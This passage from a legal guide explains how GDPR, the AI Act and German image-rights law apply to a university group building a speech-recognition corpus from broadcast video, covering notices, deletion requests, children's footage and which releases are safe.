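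The fourth row is the least certain. Software that picks one woman out of thousands of speakers has singled her out, even without her name, and one captioned broadcast is enough to supply the name. One could still argue that nobody is identified without a name.

The list of 512 numbers that summarises the voice in a clip is fairly safe to publish under copyright law. Under the GDPR, however, it may be one of the riskiest things the group could release, because speaker-recognition software works by comparing such lists.

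Article 5 of the AI Act also prohibits the use of AI systems that build facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet. A speech project has no reason to build such a database, and deleting the images early removes the temptation to do so.

### Notices, objections and deletion

Article 89 GDPR requires safeguards for research, above all data minimisation. The group should replace speakers' names with numbers, keep the key in a separate file and delete it when the research no longer needs it. This pseudonymises the clips, but they are still personal data. The group should also carry out an impact assessment, which Article 35 requires because the corpus contains sensitive data on a large scale. The Cologne court did not think that a missing assessment makes the processing itself unlawful.

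Article 14 normally requires the group to inform people within a month of obtaining their data. Article 14(5)(b) makes an exception where this would take disproportionate effort, particularly in research. If ten people speak in each of the corpus's 5,000 hours, there are 50,000 appearances, and spending ten minutes tracing the speaker in each would take over 8,000 hours. The group may then publish a notice instead, which should name the programmes, explain the purpose and give an address for objections. Presenters are easier to reach, so the group could reasonably ask the broadcaster to pass the notice on to them.

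People may object to the use of their personal data for reasons arising from their own situation. Article 21(6) GDPR lets research continue if it is necessary for a task in the public interest, and national law may restrict the right further. Article 17(3)(d) GDPR also allows a researcher to refuse deletion that would seriously impair the research, but the group will rarely be able to show this. The full 6,000 hours from the media library and the video platform make about 4.3 million five-second clips, so deleting 100 clips in which a passer-by appears would remove about 0.002% of the corpus. The group would have a stronger case for keeping a clip from the test set used to calculate a published error rate.

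To find those clips, the group needs an index that links each one to its programme and time code. It should also keep a list of deleted passages so that a later download does not restore them. Removing a clip does not undo earlier training, but the group can leave it out when training the next version of the model. Meta made a similar promise to the Cologne court.

### The right to one's own image

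Publishing recognisable pictures of people also falls under the German Art Copyright Act (*Kunsturhebergesetz*, KUG) of 1907. § 22 KUG requires a person's consent to distribute or publicly display their picture. It does not cover storage or training on the university's own machines. Deliberate violations are a criminal offence under § 33, but authorities prosecute them only at the victim's request.

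§ 23 allows some pictures to be published without consent, including pictures from the sphere of contemporary history, pictures of a landscape or place in which people are only incidental, and pictures of public gatherings. None of these exceptions applies if a legitimate interest of the person shown outweighs the interest in publication.

A news presenter is a public figure, but the contemporary history exception exists to protect the public's interest in information. It could probably cover a short clip in a paper that discusses how presenters speak. A download folder with thousands of clips of the same presenter is much harder to justify. A passer-by who gave an interview agreed, at least by her conduct, to appear in the broadcaster's report, but that consent does not extend to a dataset that strangers can copy for years. People in the background of a market scene are usually incidental,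 unless the researchers crop the picture to their faces.

Footage of children needs the most caution. Their parents have to consent to publication, and older children normally have to agree as well. Children's data also merits special protection under Recital 38 GDPR. Unless the group is studying children's speech, it should leave out children's programmes and delete interviews with children.

German courts still apply the KUG to journalism, but how far it applies elsewhere alongside the GDPR is disputed, so the group should satisfy both. § 27(4) BDSG is stricter for researchers than the KUG. It permits them to publish personal data only with consent, or if publication is indispensable for presenting findings about events of contemporary history. Many state acts have a similar rule. The KUG does not cover voices, but the general right of personality protects them.

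### What is safe to release?

| Release | What can identify people | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Raw video | Face, voice, statements, surroundings | Highest |
| Transcripts | Names, and wording that others can look up | High for private individuals |
| Key points | Facial proportions, movement, links to the source | Medium |
| Trained recogniser | Memorised names or statements | Usually lowest, but the group has to test it |

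Blurring faces does not make a video anonymous, because the voice remains and anyone can compare the clip with the original programme. Removing a passer-by's name from a transcript also achieves little if searching the subtitles for her words, such as "I stopped voting after my husband's stroke", leads to the interview.

Key points omit a person's clothes and skin, but 68 points on a face still record its proportions. If the file also gives the video's address, users can open the video and see who it is. The table of links, which works well under copyright law, can also contain personal data. For example, a time code labelled "woman, about 60, slurred speech" adds a description of her health that the broadcaster never published. The group should drop such labels for private individuals or publish them only as totals.

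The EDPB requires that the likelihood of extracting personal data from the model, or of obtaining it through queries, be insignificant for every person in the training data. Authorities should expect developers to test a public model more than an internal one, because unknown people can attack a public model in unknown ways. Passing these tests shows only that the model resists the attacks the developer tried.

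A recogniser has a good chance of meeting this standard. The main risk is that it reproduces names from the corpus, so the group should remove clips in which private individuals introduce themselves, then test whether silence or noise makes the model output names from the remaining clips. A model fine-tuned to imitate one presenter's voice cannot meet the standard, because the board treats such models as containing personal data by design.

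Mistakes in training can also affect later users of the model. If a company adopts a model that still contains personal data, the EDPB expects it to check whether the developer obtained that data lawfully. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its use, even if the training was unlawful. The group should therefore publish its test results and a description of its sources with the weights, so that a company can make that check without asking for the recordings.
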